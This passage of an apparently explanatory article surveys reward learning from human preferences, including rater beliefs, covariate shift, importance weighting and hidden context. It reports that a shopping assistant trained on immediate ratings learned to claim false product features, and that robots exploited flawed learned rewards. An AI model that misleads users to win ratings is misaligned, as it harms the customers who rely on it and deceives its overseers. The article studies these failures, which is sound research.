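|---|---|---|---|---|
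| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent with 10% random moves, assuming perfect control gave a better result than the correct belief, so the belief's accuracy isn't the only thing that affects the result. Some of the other differences are small.

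A human study tested whether such beliefs affect choices. Participants compared pairs of simulated clips of legal driving, in which one car saved time and the other was more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After quality checks, each group had 46 people.

Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than less cautious, a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

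Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters typical recordings of the current policy before they judge, and updating the recordings as training continues. The recordings have to be representative, since a developer could steer the results by selecting flattering ones.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Correcting every rater's beliefs may be impossible, especially when an AI system understands a task better than its raters do. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead try to learn people's goals despite their mistaken beliefs. They assume that a person scores a fragment by its bootstrapped return:

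score(σ) = Σr + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The developer fits both r and V to the choices, then keeps r as the reward and discards V.

In the card game, the two raters disagree about the value of having one diamond on the table. But suppose they compare a fragment containing the first and second diamonds with one that starts after the first diamond and contains only the second. Both fragments end with two diamonds, so V cancels. Both raters are indifferent, so the developer can infer that the first diamond earns nothing by itself. A model fitted to many comparisons can therefore attribute the raters' disagreement to V and recover the same reward from both.

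Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid, and so placed a high value on every corner. The two often made different choices between three-step fragments, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V was large compared with the rewards, and faster when both fragments ended in the same state.

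Their theorem requires several things of the rater:

- A reward that depends only on the observed state and action can express the person's goals.
- The person imagines the same kind of future after every fragment, with one fixed policy and one fixed set of rules for the environment.
- In that imagined future, the starting point has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs.
- The person chooses the fragment they prefer more than half the time, and the data eventually cover every pair of fragments, including ones of different lengths.

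The last condition is a problem for chatbots. Under the formula, comparisons of single actions can't separate r from V if each action leads to a fixed next state, because a reward equal to r + V explains the choices just as well. So when people compare single answers to the same prompt, the learned score still includes their expectations about the rest of the conversation.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the developer assumes the wrong preference model. The table shows whether unlimited data guarantee a reward that matches the person's goals, assuming in the two regret rows that the developer knows how the environment works:

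| How the person chooses | Developer fits partial return | Developer fits regret | Developer fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with incorrect beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model is the safest of the three, but it still fails for people who judge by regret and misunderstand the environment. It can be hard for a developer to tell whether a person judges by regret or by bootstrapped return, because the two predict exactly the same choices when both fragments start in the same state, nothing is random, and the person's estimates are optimal.

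### Showing raters the consequences

Developers can also show raters what happens next, so that they have less to imagine. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) applied this to ambiguous requests. A rater who sees only the conversation so far may prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would lead to a better answer later. The researchers simulated the turns that would follow each response and labelled the response by its expected outcome. Models trained on these labels scored 5% higher on a measure of how well they recovered the answers different users wanted.

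A chatbot's advice can influence what the rater expects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, might have to ask the assistant which models have it. If the customer rates the conversation before buying anything, a false but encouraging answer can earn a high rating, and training then rewards the assistant for making people optimistic.

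The researchers scored how well customers actually did from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained a model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero, and the model learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

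In an alternative called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer decides what to buy and learns whether the product meets the requirement before the rater judges the conversation. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so the assistant can't improve its rating by describing a bad product as a good one. A language model played both the customer and the rater during training.

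Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the resulting assistants in ten shopping scenarios:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well customers did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return items | 64% | 23% |

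People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. Training with simulated outcomes also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, it led to an average accuracy of 50%, compared with 43% after training on immediate ratings and 44% for the original model.

Shopping is a favourable case because one purchase settles whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of events to need simulations that adapt to each situation. Someone also has to decide what the simulated customer does next. If real customers would instead ask more questions or ignore the advice, a rating that is accurate for the simulated customer may be wrong for them.

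## Reward models trained on an earlier model's answers

A reward model fitted to people's choices between two finished summaries of the same article can depend on the model that wrote the summaries, because that model determined which kinds of summary the raters saw. This can happen even though nothing after the comparison could affect the score.

### Covariate shift

Suppose readers like 200-word answers best. These have a true score of 1, and answers of 100 or 300 words have a true score of 0. By the logistic formula, readers then choose a 200-word answer over either of the others 73% of the time. The developer's reward model is too simple to represent this, because all it can do is multiply the length, in hundreds of words, by a number θ. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting θ depends on who wrote the answers:

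| Author of the answers | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | Best-fitting θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 30% | 10% | +0.31 |
| New policy | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.31 |

The earlier model rarely wrote 300 words, so most of the informative comparisons were between answers of 100 and 200 words, and the longer answer usually won. Training with θ = +0.31 therefore makes long answers more common. Once they are common, the best θ is negative. If training with the old θ continued until every answer had 300 words, the learned score would keep rising while the average true score fell from 0.3 to 0.

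Statisticians call this covariate shift. The inputs change, but readers still judge any given input the same way. The shift matters here because the reward model can't represent the readers' judgement exactly, so it fits best where the earlier model's answers were concentrated. A reward model with a separate score for each length would recover the true scores, up to a constant, from either set of comparisons, since every pair of lengths occurs in both.

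*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems in which the model can represent the true relationship, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood fitting on the old data by more than a constant factor, even when the goal is to predict outputs for the new inputs. Weighting the old data to resemble the new is less efficient in that case, but it also works when the model can't represent the true relationship.

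Reward models for games and text are rarely perfectly accurate. In an Atari experiment from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Over time, the reward model's scores for the agent rose while the agent's game score fell sharply.

### Weighting the comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weights to correct the data from which the reward model is learned.

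Let L_π(θ) be the reward model's average error, or loss, on pairs of answers written by the current policy π. Let θ° be the best parameters for the earlier model's answers and θ\* the best parameters for π's answers. Then:

L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ\*)

The two sides are typically equal only before the first policy update, when π is still the earlier model. After that, more comparisons of the earlier model's answers bring the estimate closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that unlimited data doesn't remove its error. The policy updates based on it are generally inconsistent too.

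The correction multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the weight is:

w = [π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x)] / [β(y₁ | x) × β(y₂ | x)]

The full probability of a recorded comparison also includes the chance that a rater prefers y₁. This chance cancels because it is the same whichever model wrote the answers.

In the length example, the ratio is 1/6 for 100-word answers, 1 for 200-word answers and 6 for 300-word answers. A comparison between a 200-word and a 300-word answer therefore gets a weight of 6, and one between a 100-word and a 200-word answer gets 1/6. Refitting the reward model with these weights gives θ = −0.31, the best value for the new policy, without any new ratings.

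Large weights make the estimate less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted estimate's excess loss is at most:

4W × R + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ))

Here N is the number of comparisons, and R measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise. R shrinks as N grows. Both terms are proportional to W, so keeping the bound constant takes roughly W² times as many comparisons as when W is 1. In the length example, a pair of 300-word answers has a weight of 36, so it would take about 1,300 times as many. With 100,000 comparisons, C = 2 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.017 when W is 1 and 0.62 when W is 36. Guessing at random has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when W is 36, although the actual error may be much smaller.

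Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that even a consistent reward model doesn't guarantee the best policy. In the length example, the best θ is zero whenever 100-word and 300-word answers are equally common. A developer who refitted θ after every update could therefore stop with half the answers too short and half too long.

### Retraining in stages

Refitting a reward model after every update would be too expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages:

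1. Fit a reward model to the original comparisons, and use it to train the policy on 100,000 of the policy's own answers.
2. Calculate new weights for the same comparisons using the current policy, and refit the reward model.
3. Continue training with the new reward model. Penalize the policy for moving away from where it was at the start of this stage, and no longer from the original model.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

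They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, used in place of people, labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred a model's answer to a reference answer. For standard reinforcement learning, they used PPO, except with the largest model, where they used a related algorithm called GRPO.

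| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
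| Standard reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| Three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. WPO weights DPO's comparisons using only the current policy's probabilities, without dividing by the earlier model's. RLP-SPG refits the reward model on the current policy's answers, using labels that a program generates.

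Training in three stages beat standard reinforcement learning by 9 to 28 percentage points on summaries, but by only about 3 points on chatbot requests. Only the results in the first column are averages over several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the large reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The three-stage version took about a fifth more computing time than standard training.

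It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% in one test, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't need a new reward model. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into 1.014. Whole answers can have much more extreme ratios, so the flattened weights still vary, but far less than the theorem requires. Powers up to 30 times larger gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. Refitting the reward model in stages with equal weights would be a useful comparison, but it is missing.

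The strongest evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward model with only four hidden units. Three stages with unflattened weights led to a nearly optimal policy, while standard training stopped improving early.

### Adapting the reward model to new answers

Importance weights require the earlier model's probability for every rated answer. A developer who bought a dataset, or merged answers from several sources, may not have these probabilities. DIAL, a method from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), needs only the rated comparisons and a sample of unrated answers from the new policy.

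DIAL trains one network with two outputs. The first output predicts people's preferences on the rated answers. The second estimates how far apart the rated and unrated answers are in the network's internal representation, using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training adjusts the representation to shrink this distance while keeping the preference predictions accurate. Wu and Choudhury prove a bound of the form:

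error on new answers ≤ error on rated answers + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar answers. Unlike importance weights, this distance is still defined when the two kinds of answer don't overlap at all.

In one test, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers after each round of reinforcement learning. The training used questions that a model should sometimes answer and sometimes refuse. The policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. In other tests, DIAL raised a reward model's average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the ratings were in English and the new answers were in Korean, Thai or Chinese.

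But similar representations don't guarantee similar quality. Wu and Choudhury describe an odd-one-out task in which the rated examples contain a vegetable among fruits and the new ones a fruit among vegetables. The network could match fruits with vegetables and still learn the wrong rule, "pick whatever isn't a fruit". DIAL avoided such errors in their tests, but nothing in the unrated data rules them out.

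Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers avoid this ambiguity but require more rating work. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of collection and retraining narrowed the gap between learned and true rewards. The gains began to level off after three rounds, and the gap never closed completely. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable option, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

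Collecting fresh data also lets the policy influence its own future reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers. For instance, if the policy writes only long answers, raters can't show that they prefer short ones.

### Features that accompany good answers

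A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for people's choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

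They ran the same experiment on two other tasks, with 52,326 simulated comparisons for each. The reward model's input included all the features that determined the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

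The unseen comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, so high accuracy on them didn't reveal the problem. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with a high reward, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun, which the learned reward scored far above successful reaching. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for leaving the training distribution, but its performance got worse.

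Language has similar correlations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used a dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then varied how strongly the two went together in the training data. The shifted test used answers where the correlation was negative:

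| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy on shifted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation across the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data resembles the third row. Unlimited data would solve this particular problem, because some training answers are truthful but ignore the instructions, and others follow the instructions but are untruthful. If two features always occurred together, no amount of data could separate their effects.

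### Raters' unrecorded aims

Sometimes the cause of a preference isn't in the data. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the trained robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. It brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information harmed the learned reward, not the robot's ability to act.

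Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean any unrecorded influence on ratings, including who the rater is and what instructions they followed. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it adds 1.2 points of value on average, but 80% of raters prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

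More ratings wouldn't help. If low-income students gained only 2 points, the average value would be −0.4, but every rater would make the same choice as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover the average value from anonymous comparisons alone. Standard training instead ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

Borda(y) = Σ D(y′) × P(y preferred to y′)

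Here D(y′) is how often the answer y′ appears among the alternatives. Because the formula contains D, the ranking depends on the model that wrote the alternatives. Some people may still want the Borda winner, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as a compromise to which no group strongly objects.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of rater:

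| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two answers appear equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the sample, the learned ranking correctly puts answer 2 above answer 1. If it makes up 4%, the order reverses. The Borda counts differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in both cases, but the reversal happens even with unlimited data and every answer represented. The reward model can give each answer any score, but no single set of scores reproduces the choices of a mixed population. Covariate shift is therefore a problem again, no matter how flexible the reward model is.

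Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context in a real dataset where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Ratings used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
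|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without recording the aim | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the reward model predicted a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers used a value near the bottom of that range. Answers on which the two aims conflict have a wide range, so they get a low score. Using these low scores reduces the harm from the missing information but does not recover it.

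In the same dataset, people testing for harmlessness also wrote different prompts from people seeking help. A rater's aim therefore influenced both the question and the judgement, which makes it a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with artificial labels that scored every answer for both aims. The reward models received the aim as an input, and the experiment varied how often it matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, every model was less than 55% accurate on mismatched cases, close to guessing. Accuracy improved as training included more mismatched cases. It improved further when the model had separate outputs for the two aims and a penalty for encoding the aim in its internal representation.

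### The limits of reweighting

Importance weights based on answer probabilities change how much each comparison counts, but not who made it. Suppose 90% of the people who ask a technical medical question are experts. If 80% of experts and 20% of other people prefer an answer full of jargon, that answer wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Among a general public with 10% experts, it would win 26%. Whatever importance weights the two answers get, the recorded preference between them stays at 74%.

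Exact weights can make a ranking worse. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, suppose the earlier model wrote the third answer 2% of the time and the new policy writes it 4% of the time. Exact weights make the old data match the new policy, and this changes the Borda ranking from the right order to the wrong one. This is an inference from the formula, not a published experiment.

| Problem | Can importance weights repair it? | Other remedies |
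|---|---|---|
| The reward model is too simple, but the ratings cover the new policy's answers well | Yes, if the developer knows both models' answer probabilities | A more flexible reward model |
| The earlier model almost never wrote such answers | No, the weights become huge or the answers are missing | Fresh comparisons |
| Two features nearly always occur together | Only if enough comparisons separate them | Answers written to separate them |
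| Raters differ in unrecorded ways | No | Recording each rater's aim or reasons |
| Raters' aims influenced their prompts | No | Assigning prompts to raters at random |

Random assignment makes a rater's aim independent of the prompt, but raters with different aims will still disagree, so the developer has to decide how to combine their judgements. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) also points to a method that uses an instrumental variable, like the extra treatment room in the hospital example, to remove confounding from preference data.
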